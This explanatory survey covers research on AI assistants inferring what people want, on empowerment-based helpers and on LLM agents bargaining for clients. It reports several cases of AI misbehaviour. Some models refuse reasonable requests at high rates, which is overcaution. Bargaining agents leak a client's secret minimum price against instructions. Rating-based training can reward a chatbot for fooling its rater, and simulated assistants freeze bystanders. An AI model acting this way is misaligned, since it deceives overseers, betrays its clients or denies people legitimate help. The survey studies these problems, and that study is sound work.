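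The standards also differ in whether rescaling one player's payoffs can change the result. Doubling all of Column's payoffs would make the totals for Bach and Stravinsky equal, but the coin toss would still have the highest product. Someone who doubts that payoffs can be compared between people may therefore prefer the product, but others wouldn't have to accept it.

Stastny and colleagues trained AI agents separately, with full knowledge of each other's payoffs, and had them play together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the concert, they did somewhat worse with unfamiliar partners trained to the same standard of fairness and much worse with partners trained to a different one. Agents using LOLA, which has no explicit standard of fairness, had the same trouble because separate training runs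 led to different outcomes.

In a coin-collecting game, some agents also mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating. They used a form of tit for tat and punished partners who were only trying to make the division more equal. When people bargained over lottery tickets, each side could point to a different division as fair, and negotiations sometimes failed.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. When an agent sees that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its list instead of punishing the partner. In tests with the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

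This flexibility can be exploited. If Row's agent accepts either the highest total or a more equal division, and Column's accepts only the more equal one, they will end up at Stravinsky, and Column will have gained from its agent's stubbornness. Developers who foresee this have a reason to build stubborn agents too, and two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing. Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be fully protected against both exploitation and failed agreements.

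Each of their agents could also see exactly what the other stood to gain, an advantage people seldom have. If Column's payoffs were private, Row couldn't tell whether Column insisted on Stravinsky because it believed in equality or because it loved Stravinsky.

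## Can an AI assistant help a person without knowing what that person wants?

An assistant that fetches drinks will often not know whether someone wants tea or coffee. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to the person and the wrong one nothing, and the assistant considers tea and coffee equally likely. A guess is right half the time, so guessing is worth 0.5 on average. If the assistant asks, the person gets the right drink but is interrupted, so asking is worth 1 minus whatever value the interruption takes away. The assistant could also put a pot of each within reach. The person then gets the right drink but has to pour it, so this option is worth, say, 0.8.

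Without good evidence of what the person wants, the assistant should ask if a question lowers the payoff by less than 0.2, and put out both pots if it lowers the payoff by more. Guessing is best only if the assistant is more than 80% sure, since otherwise both pots would be better, and its remaining doubt is smaller than the loss from asking. If a question lowers the payoff by 0.05, the assistant should guess only when it is more than 95% sure.

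Some people find clarifying questions more of a burden than others do. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models in *HumanAgencyBench* on six behaviours that help people keep control of their own decisions, such as asking for clarification when a request leaves out something crucial. They found that the models' support for this control was low to moderate overall. But they acknowledge that an experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and still prefer the model's best guess to a question.

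With the two pots, the assistant only has to know that the person wants one of the two drinks, not which one. Researchers have developed ways to work out what a person wants and ways to make it easier for them to get whatever they want.

### A goal that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the first kind as a game between a person and a robot, now known as an assistance game. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, but at first only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Because the payoff is shared, the person, unlike someone buying or selling a bicycle, has no reason to bluff and only has to make their goal clear to the robot.

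Suppose Ann is shelving novels by colour while a robot watches to learn how to help. If she were alone, she might start with the two nearest books, which are both red and both by Jane Austen. But the robot couldn't tell from this whether she was sorting by colour or by author. Starting with a red Austen and a red Dickens would help it more. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if alone is not the best strategy in such a game, and that the best strategy may involve active teaching.

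The model assumes that the person knows what they want, which isn't always true. Someone may be certain they want to retire to a cottage by the sea without ever having spent a winter there. An assistant that took this as settled would start looking for cottages to buy, while one that allowed for the person being wrong might suggest renting one for the winter first.

### What behaviour leaves open

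People who know what they want don't always act on it. Suppose Ben eats crisps every evening and throws away the salad in his fridge. He may prefer crisps, or he may wish he ate salad but give in to temptation. An assistant that does his shopping should buy crisps in the first case and only salad in the second. Watching him for another year wouldn't show which is true, because he would behave the same way in both cases.

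An assistant can't work out what a person wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The explanation that the person wanted to do exactly what they did is very simple and fits any behaviour, but it treats every mistake as a preference. Asking the person helps only if the assistant can assume that the answer reflects what they want rather than what they think they ought to want.

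An assistant therefore needs some assumption about how people err, and this assumption affects what it does. Suppose the person who wants a drink glances at the teapot. If the assistant assumes that people glance at the drink they want 90% of the time, it is 90% sure the person wants tea. Pouring the tea is worth 0.9, which is better than putting out both pots. If it assumes that people glance at the drink they want only 60% of the time, pouring the tea is worth 0.6, and putting out both pots is better. The assistant can't tell from the glance alone which assumption is correct.

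### Building a house from hints

In practice, an assistant can sometimes infer a complicated goal well enough to be useful. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a game based on Minecraft in which a person builds a house out of blocks. The assistant can also place and remove blocks, but it can't see the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals.

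A standard learning method failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early changes were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which kind of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The system then uses these estimates to search ahead for useful moves.

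A simulated person needed 245 actions to build the house alone. With this assistant, the person needed 179 and completed slightly more of the house. The assistant built about a quarter of it. Another assistant, which had learned by imitating an expert human helper, saved the person only about four actions.

Real people then built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it could work out the right height and remove the rest.

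The assistant's success depended on a realistic model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated builders that aimed to score as many points as they could. One of these finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and these builders were bad at predicting people's individual moves. The simulated builder that worked best combined planning with imitation of five real people, whom the researchers recorded in 18 sessions.

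Those five people were building from a plan the researchers had given them, so the researchers knew what each person was trying to do and could see where their actions fell short. Nobody has a plan like that for Ben's evenings, so the experiment avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem without solving it. The assistant had also learned what houses usually look like by practising on many others, which is aggregate knowledge of preferences, as in Harsanyi's model.

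Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the moves and a hidden task as the goal. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, which can reward a chatbot for fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on whether the person gets what they wanted. The assistant might also ask more questions, since it would gain from reducing its uncertainty. The Minecraft experiments don't test this proposal.

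### Help without a goal

Some tasks in the Minecraft game, such as digging a foundation, require very little knowledge of the finished house. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes an assistant that provides only this kind of help. In its example, a person stands in a room with four doors, A to D, which a robot can open. The person wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer this may wrongly guess B and open only that door. A robot designed to leave the person free to go anywhere opens B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

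This second robot increases the person's empowerment, which measures how much their actions influence what happens later. The mathematical measure is the mutual information between the person's action *a* and the later state *s*⁺, given the present state *s*:

*I*(*a*; *s*⁺ | *s*) = average of log₂ [*P*(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*s*⁺ | *s*)]

The fraction divides the probability of the later state given the action by its probability before the action is known. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose either of two doors, which lead to different rooms. Before the choice, each room has a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, one has a probability of 1, so the measure is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If both doors led to the same room, the choice would make no difference and the measure would be 0. If each door had a 10% chance of leading to the wrong room, the measure would be about 0.53 bits.

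Du and colleagues use the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce. When each action has only one possible result, this value is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

They compared this approach with goal inference in a simulation. A person stood in the middle of a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. The table also includes an assistant that knew the goal.

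| What the assistant went by | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| **The actual goal** | 100% | 1.9 |
| **Two possible goals, one of them right** | 100% | 2.6 |
| **Two possible goals, both wrong** | 55% | 3.3 |
| **Every square as a possible goal** | 50% | 2.3 |
| **The person's empowerment** | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference worked well when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When the list was very long or left out the right goal, the assistant sometimes moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the trial stalled until time ran out. The empowerment assistant always freed the person but took longer. Results were similar when the person started in a corner, but goal inference failed in at most 10% of those trials.

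Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a spacecraft in a computer game with the help of an AI copilot. The copilot couldn't see the landing site, but received a reward in training when the craft landed there. One version also received a small bonus for being in positions from which random moves led to widely scattered places. This measure is a rough substitute for empowerment and is quicker to calculate. Players landed 33% of the time with this version and 17% with the other. The bonus had taught the copilot to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

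### From influence to reward

Having influence over what happens is not the same as getting what one wants. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a link between the two. They use effective empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves instead of on the best possible way of choosing:

*ℰ* = average of Σ *γ*^*t* × *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)

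This adds up the person's influence over all time steps *t*, giving later steps less weight. The later state *s*⁺ lies a random number of steps ahead, and the closer *γ* is to 1, the further ahead it tends to be. The assistant learns to make *ℰ* as large as possible without ever estimating what the person wants. It estimates *ℰ* by learning to predict later states with and without knowing the person's action, then comparing the two predictions.

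The theorem is that, if *γ* is close enough to 1,

√*ℰ* ≤ (*β*/*e*) × *J*

Here *J* is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number *β* describes how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones, and *e* is about 2.718. If *β* is 5 and *ℰ* is 0.5, for example, the average reward must be at least 0.38. The proof runs roughly as follows:

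1. Someone's present action helps to predict the distant future only because it reveals their goal. High empowerment therefore means that their actions reveal a lot about their goal.
2. If every action served the goal equally well, the person would choose at random and reveal nothing about it.
3. So if their actions reveal a lot, some actions must serve the goal much better than others. The person tends to choose those, and gets a good reward as a result.

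The theorem gives only a minimum for the average reward, so an assistant could raise the minimum from 0.2 to 0.3 while the actual average fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach any state, and that their mistakes follow a particular pattern, in which they choose an action less often the worse it is.

The most questionable assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all possible states. Suppose an assistant can unlock either a cupboard with tea and coffee or one with eight kinds of vinegar. If the person is equally likely to want any of the ten, the vinegar cupboard is the better choice because it offers eight outcomes (3 bits) rather than two (1 bit). But vinegar is useless to someone who wants a hot drink. Myers and colleagues note that other spreads of goals require a correction in favour of the states that people are more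 likely to want. The assistant would need to know something about people's preferences to make that correction.

The experiments paired the empowerment assistant with simulated cooks, not real people, in the cooking game Overcooked. In three kitchens, the cooks scored between 21% and 40% more with this assistant than with one that moved at random. An assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward did about as well as the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third. In one example, the empowerment assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the cook's action, but it may not have been the quickest way to make soup.

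### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest the next piece of code as someone programs. These assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong.

The training method, Empower, teaches an assistant when to stop suggesting code. It starts with a finished program and cuts it off at a random point. A language model estimates how likely each next token, or short piece of text, was. Suppose the next four tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. As each token is added, the probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.99 to 0.94, 0.85 and then 0.42. If the threshold for this probability is 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to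 the programmer.

The reasoning is that predictable text involves no real decision, so programmers lose little influence if the assistant writes it. But text can be unpredictable and still not matter. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess, but it makes no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with language models as the programmer. They report that it raised the programmer's success rate by 192% on average, compared with an assistant fine-tuned to make suggestions of a fixed length. In their detailed results, only one pair of models gained that much, solving 28.2% of the problems instead of 9.7%. Across all six pairs, the gains over an assistant fine-tuned on 20-token suggestions range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%. Fine-tuning on fixed lengths also made some assistants worse than they were before.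 Compared with assistants that weren't fine-tuned, Empower's gains range from 19% to 175%.

Eighteen people worked on a programming problem, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. One used Empower and the other was an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen people said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

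The study measured what people accepted and preferred, but not whether they solved more problems. They may have preferred one assistant partly because it made fewer and shorter suggestions, regardless of content. People rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from each assistant, so even the better one usually didn't write what they wanted.

### When more options don't help

An assistant that knows the person's goal can do better than one that only keeps the person's options open. In the block simulation, knowing the goal cut the average number of steps from 4.8 to 1.9. Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is not the best method when the assistant can infer goals accurately, and they suggest combining the two. For instance, an assistant that had mistakenly put a block on the goal could switch to increasing empowerment, and would then move the block away.

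Some tasks also require choosing one option and giving up the rest. When Du and colleagues gave the spacecraft's copilot too large a bonus, it kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because landing would have ended the player's ability to go anywhere else. An agent that bargains for a client has a similar problem, because it must eventually accept an offer.

People sometimes want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far less choice of holidays, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them. The players who signed a contract to fine defectors also gave up the option of defecting without a fine, and both gained as a result. An assistant that only counted its user's options would have advised against signing.

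### Other people in the room

Giving one person more control can leave someone else with less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a simulation with an assistant, its user and a bystander on a small grid with boxes. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had moved at random.

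| What the assistant could do | It maximised the user's empowerment | It inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Push boxes next to it** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push or pull boxes next to it** | 56% | 61% |
| **Move any box** | 31% | 58% |
| **Move any box and freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. In the last two, the assistant that inferred the user's goal harmed the bystander far more, so knowing what the user wants can make an assistant more dangerous to other people. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing one goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander whenever it can. The empowerment assistant already allows for a bystander who moves at random, so it gains less from freezing them.

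The measure can count a loss for the bystander even when the assistant does nothing to them. In some layouts, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner. The measure compares this with an assistant that moves at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. The percentages would probably be lower if the comparison were with having no assistant.

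Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the others, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum weights both people equally, but other weights are possible, so someone has to decide how much each person counts, as with the machine that served both Alice and Bob. Shared norms about who may block whom might settle some of these conflicts.

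### Which futures count?

An assistant that ignores goals still needs a rule for which futures count as different. The robot with the four doors leaves door D shut because it leads to the same place as door C. That choice is right if the person only cares where they end up, but someone who likes the view from the corridor behind D would want that door open. Whoever writes the rule has to judge which differences people care about.

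Effective empowerment partly meets this objection because it depends on what people actually do. If nobody ever reaches for the vinegar, being able to reach it adds nothing to their effective empowerment. Myers and colleagues therefore describe their assistant as helping people reach only the states they want. But the assistant now relies on people's behaviour to judge what is useful, so Ben's crisps are a problem again. It would count the crisps among his useful options and the salad as one he never uses.

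The formula can even give a lower score when a person can get what she strongly prefers. Suppose Ann always takes tea when she can, and otherwise picks coffee or water at random. When tea is available, her choice is predictable, so her effective empowerment is 0. If the assistant hides the tea, her choice becomes unpredictable and the measure rises to 1 bit, although she is worse off. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers a person's average reward over many possible goals and Ann has only one.

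Information about preferences also enters through the training data. In Ellis and colleagues' experiments, the model that estimated how predictable the code was was given only the code so far, not the problem to solve, so it could estimate only what a programmer would usually write next. The assistant therefore relied on what programmers in general tend to want and had no information about what a particular programmer was trying to do.

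Such aggregate knowledge works less well for people with unusual wishes. An assistant that has learned from an office where people drink tea and coffee will put out both for everyone. If there is a 30% chance that a new colleague wants water, the two pots are worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to that person on average. Asking what they would like is better unless it reduces the payoff by more than 0.44.

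## Do AI agents bargain better when they know what the other side wants?

Suppose Ben is buying a van from Ann. They have roughly agreed on a price, but not on the delivery date or the warranty. Delivery this week instead of next month is worth £300 to Ben and would cost Ann £100 in overtime. A one-year warranty is worth £100 to Ben, but Ann expects it to cost her £300 in repairs.

They could meet halfway on both issues, with delivery in two weeks and a six-month warranty. If meeting halfway halves each gain and loss, Ben gains £200 and Ann loses £200, so together they gain nothing. They could instead agree on delivery this week and no warranty. Ben then gains £300 and Ann loses £100, so if he pays her £200 more for the van, each ends up £100 better off.

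When a deal has several issues, both sides can gain if each gives way on what it values less. Changing the price alone can't do this, because a higher price gives the seller exactly what it takes from the buyer. As with the apples and oranges, the facts alone aren't enough to find the best deal, so an agent that bargains for Ben should do better if it knows what Ann cares about. In experiments, LLM agents have done better with this knowledge only some of the time.

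### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two LLM agents negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, model, colour, delivery date and warranty. Each agent received new random preferences over these terms in each trial. An agent scored 1 for its ideal contract and 0 if there was no deal.

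In some trials, an agent also saw a summary that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. The summary came with advice, such as never to give the other side something it wanted without getting something back. The researchers ran 100 trials for each of four conditions:

| Who saw the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint welfare | Failed deals | Joint welfare, failures as 0 |
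|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.954 |
| **Only the buyer** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.973 |
| **Only the seller** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.874 |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.987 |

The sum of the two agents' scores rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when both had a summary. But when only the seller had one, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044.

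These averages appear to cover only completed deals. The paper states this for its second experiment, and its chart for the first shows only trials that ended in agreement. The last column of the table therefore counts a failed deal as 0 for both sides. With failed deals included, giving the summary only to the seller lowers joint welfare from 0.954 to 0.874, and the buyer no longer gains, averaging 0.56 instead of 0.57. But the rise in failed deals from 13% to 22% could be due to chance, since each condition had 100 trials.

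The gain from informing both sides also shrank, to 0.033, and it disappeared when a second experiment repeated the comparison. In that experiment, 13% of informed pairs failed to reach a deal, compared with 5% of uninformed pairs. Counting failures as 0, joint welfare was 1.014 for informed pairs and 1.045 for uninformed pairs.

Information did improve the contracts that the agents signed. Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each contract's pair of scores was from the scores of the nearest efficient contract. In the second experiment, the average distance was 0.084 for uninformed pairs and 0.053 for informed ones.

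### Giving without getting

The agents seem to have understood the summaries. Another language model read their written reasoning and picked out their beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and got the direction of the preference right. By the middle of the negotiation, about 70% of informed buyers' beliefs were correct, while informed sellers improved more slowly. The answers were in the prompt, so this shows only that the agents had read and remembered them.

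The agents were bad at asking for something in return for concessions. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended mainly on the first price either side proposed, and only weakly on how much each side cared about price.

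The prompts may explain part of this, since they described making a deal as important and any deal better than walking away as worth having. Every agent received these instructions, and one that takes them seriously may use a list of the other side's preferences to please that side.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a template that required an agent, before each offer, to name one term it would give up and one it wanted in return. This didn't help. Among informed pairs, the distance from an efficient contract barely changed, from 0.053 to 0.058, and failed deals rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, both sides proposed sensible swaps, but the seller's undid the buyer's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance for its old car. The seller then offered to include the accessories, but only if the allowance went back down to $5,000.

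These agents all used Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released in April 2025. The researchers repeated both experiments with DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Informing only the seller again helped the buyer and not the seller, but informing both sides worked better than it had with Qwen. With failures counted as 0, it raised joint welfare from 0.935 to 1.030 in the first experiment and from 0.981 to 1.004 in the second. So the pair usually gained a little from the information, but the agent that held it didn't reliably benefit. Both models were more than a year old when the paper appeared.

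### A ranking or exact values

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and varied how much detail the agents had about each other's preferences. In one game, two copies of the same model trade goods, each trying to gain as much as it can for itself. Each can see what goods the other has.

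Suppose Ann has two bags of rice and Ben has two bags of beans. Each values a bag of their own food at 1 and a bag of the other's at 3. They might make any of these trades:

| Trade | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One rice for one beans** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Two rice for two beans** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **One rice for two beans** | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Knowing that Ben prefers rice to beans is enough for Ann to see that they should swap all her rice for all his beans. If she also knows that he values rice three times as much as beans, she can tell that he would still gain from giving her two bags of beans for one of rice. That trade is better for her, but their combined gain is smaller than from a full swap. If she knew only that he preferred rice, she would risk a refusal by proposing it, because he might value rice only slightly more than beans.

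In an example from the paper, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 made these same trades. They swapped one unit for one when they knew nothing about each other's values, two for two when they knew the rankings, and one for two when they knew the exact values.

The averages over 90 markets were more mixed. Replacing rankings with exact values lowered the total gain from 98% to 91% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol, and from 97% to 88% for GPT-5.1. But it raised the total from 69% to 79% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 72% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 5. A likely reason is that the first two models already found nearly all the gains using rankings, so they could use the exact values mainly to demand a larger share, while the other two could still use them to find better trades.

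Knowing exact values hurt agents more in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, with no revisions. Suppose a seller whose cost is £20 knows that a buyer would pay £90. She might ask for £80, while the buyer, who knows her cost, bids £30. They then miss a sale that would have gained them £70 in total. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next pair, and stopped at the first pair whose prices didn't meet, so one missed sale could also block later ones. When agents had exact values instead of rankings, total gains fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7.

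When two agents haggled over a single price, the effect again depended on the model. Erdogan and colleagues scored an even split of the gains as 1 and a failed deal as 0. Some pairs knew only whether any price would suit both sides, while others knew each other's exact values. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. People who bargained over lottery tickets also sometimes found it harder to agree when they knew more about each other's prizes.

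### Agreeing is the easy part

Agents in real markets will usually have to work out the other side's priorities themselves. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this with AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks such as renting a flat or ordering food. Buyers and sellers negotiate over the price and other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of delivery. The five models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

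The agents ran out of time in at most 8.2% of negotiations, but their agreements captured only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached nearly efficient contracts most often, in 21.2% of its agreements. No model reached contracts that were both fairly even and nearly efficient more than 8.9% of the time.

The test may understate how well the agents trade across issues. In tasks with several buyers or sellers, part of the loss can come from the wrong parties dealing with each other. The prompts also told agents to keep their preferences confidential, so an agent that followed instructions couldn't say which terms mattered most to its client.

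Before each message, the agents wrote down a guess about the other side's limits and tactics. When Liu and colleagues removed this step for one model, its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100 in one-to-one negotiations and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. Making these guesses seems to help, even if they aren't good enough to find the best trades.

Agents got much closer to the best result in a supply-chain test. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a seller and a buyer negotiated how many goods the buyer would order and how much it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether customer demand was high or low. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the maximum gain. But the seller knew both possible levels of demand, that they were equally likely, and how to calculate each side's profit, so it had far less to guess than an AgenticPay agent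 that didn't know the other side's list of wishes.

Liang and Xu compared the nine models with a theoretical equilibrium in which the parties settle after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal, as specified in the instructions, the models kept only 66% of the maximum gain, compared with 96% in the equilibrium. In practice, the loss from delay may be much smaller, because agents can exchange offers in seconds.

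The least capable model from each company also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and the top models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, never did. A client with a weak agent could prevent such losses by having ordinary software check the profit before the agent signs.

An agent can also close nearly every deal by charging too little. In Lei (2026), *PrefBench*, LLM agents had up to five rounds to sell a fixed package of car options to simulated buyers, without being told how much each buyer would pay. They sold to more than 99% of buyers, but the best agent averaged $6,749 in profit, compared with $6,572 for a seller that acted at random. A simple concession rule earned $14,774 without seeing the hidden preferences either, so the agents' main weakness was their strategy. Price was the only issue, so most of the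 difference was money the buyers kept rather than a loss to both sides.

### What should an agent reveal?

Ben's agent could help both sides by telling Ann that Ben cares more about delivery than about the warranty. If it also told her that quick delivery was worth £300 to him, she could charge £290 for it and leave him only £10 better off. Sharing even the ranking carries some risk, because Ann could exaggerate how hard it would be to deliver this week. But the agent has to reveal something for her to propose the right trade.

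AI agents sometimes reveal information that could hurt their clients. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of an agent selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000. The owner has told the agent to keep her $12,000 minimum secret, but when the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent tells him. He then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the owner seems keen to sell.

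Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations in which the other party pressed for information or concessions. Nine of the models were fairly selective, leaking a secret in 12% of conversations and refusing a reasonable request in 14%. This group's leak rate rose to 18% on new cases. Three other models leaked in only 3% of the original conversations but refused reasonable requests in 67%. Extra instructions and training changed the balance between leaks and unwarranted refusals, but none of the methods they tried kept both low.

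Agents can reveal private information even when nobody pressures them to. *MAGPIE* (2025) had groups of agents negotiate, some with explicit orders to keep certain items private and penalties for revealing them. According to Li and Shi, it found that agents leaked a lot even under those orders, although they were cooperating and nobody was trying to trick them. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained agents to protect their clients' interests. In its examples, the remaining leaks were facts that an agent volunteered to support a reasonable request.

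A second-price auction could reduce the need for secrecy, because bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so only 3.3% of the time, though it usually came close. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, but if the bidders' values were closer, small errors could give it to someone who valued it less.

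### Trading for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the AI company's employees. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then bargained for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

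The trial didn't vary what the agents knew about each other, so it can't show whether that knowledge helped. It did compare models in two extra markets where nobody exchanged any goods. About half the agents in those markets used Claude Opus 4.5, and the rest used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the markets, the same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller, and cost $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same person for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

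People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. Clients have little to judge an agent by if they don't know what the other side would have accepted. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 meant balanced, people with Haiku rated their deals 4.06 and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

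Agents also gave information away here. One agent looking for a bike said in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. This did little harm because every participant had the same $100 budget, but a shop's agent would exploit such a remark. Anthropic warns that people may try to trick agents into revealing information once more money is at stake. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and some had asked their agents to be nice.

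One employee's agent judged his taste well but didn't know which snowboard he already had, and it bought him an identical one.

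## Can shared norms replace knowledge of individual preferences?

A bargaining agent has to find out what the other side wants, but many dealings between strangers involve no bargaining. At a British roundabout, each driver gives way to traffic from the right and expects the others to do the same, wherever they are going. If AI agents could learn such rules, they might cooperate with strangers without learning what each one wants.

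These rules are norms, shared rules of conduct that people enforce through disapproval or punishment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that norms guide people's behaviour towards strangers, while friends and relatives also rely on their history together. Two friends may take turns paying for dinner, but a customer pays the restaurant every time. Unlike a mere convention, such as saying "hello" on the phone, a norm can also get people to do things they would rather not, such as handing in a lost wallet full of cash, because they fear disapproval.

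### Learning the rules by watching

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) designed agents that learn norms from what others do. The agents live in a simulated world with apple fields and a river. They gain by eating apples and lose a little with every action. Apples grow back faster when more of them are left nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Possible norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations, such as requiring cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty.

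Each agent assumes that the others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, but it doesn't know which norms these are. It finds out as follows, in an example with invented probabilities:

1. It starts with a list of possible norms and gives each a low probability, say 5% for the norm against taking apples from someone else's territory.
2. It sees another agent pass an apple in someone else's territory and leave it there.
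3. It works out how likely this would be with and without the norm, by calculating which actions would serve the other agent best in each case. Leaving the apple might be 90% likely with the norm and 30% likely without it.
4. It updates the probability. Since leaving the apple is three times as likely with the norm, the odds triple and the probability rises from 5% to 14%.
5. It keeps watching. After six such observations, the probability is 97%. If an agent then takes an apple, which is 10% likely with the norm and 70% likely without it, the probability falls to 85%.
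6. It follows any norm whose probability is above a threshold, such as 95%.

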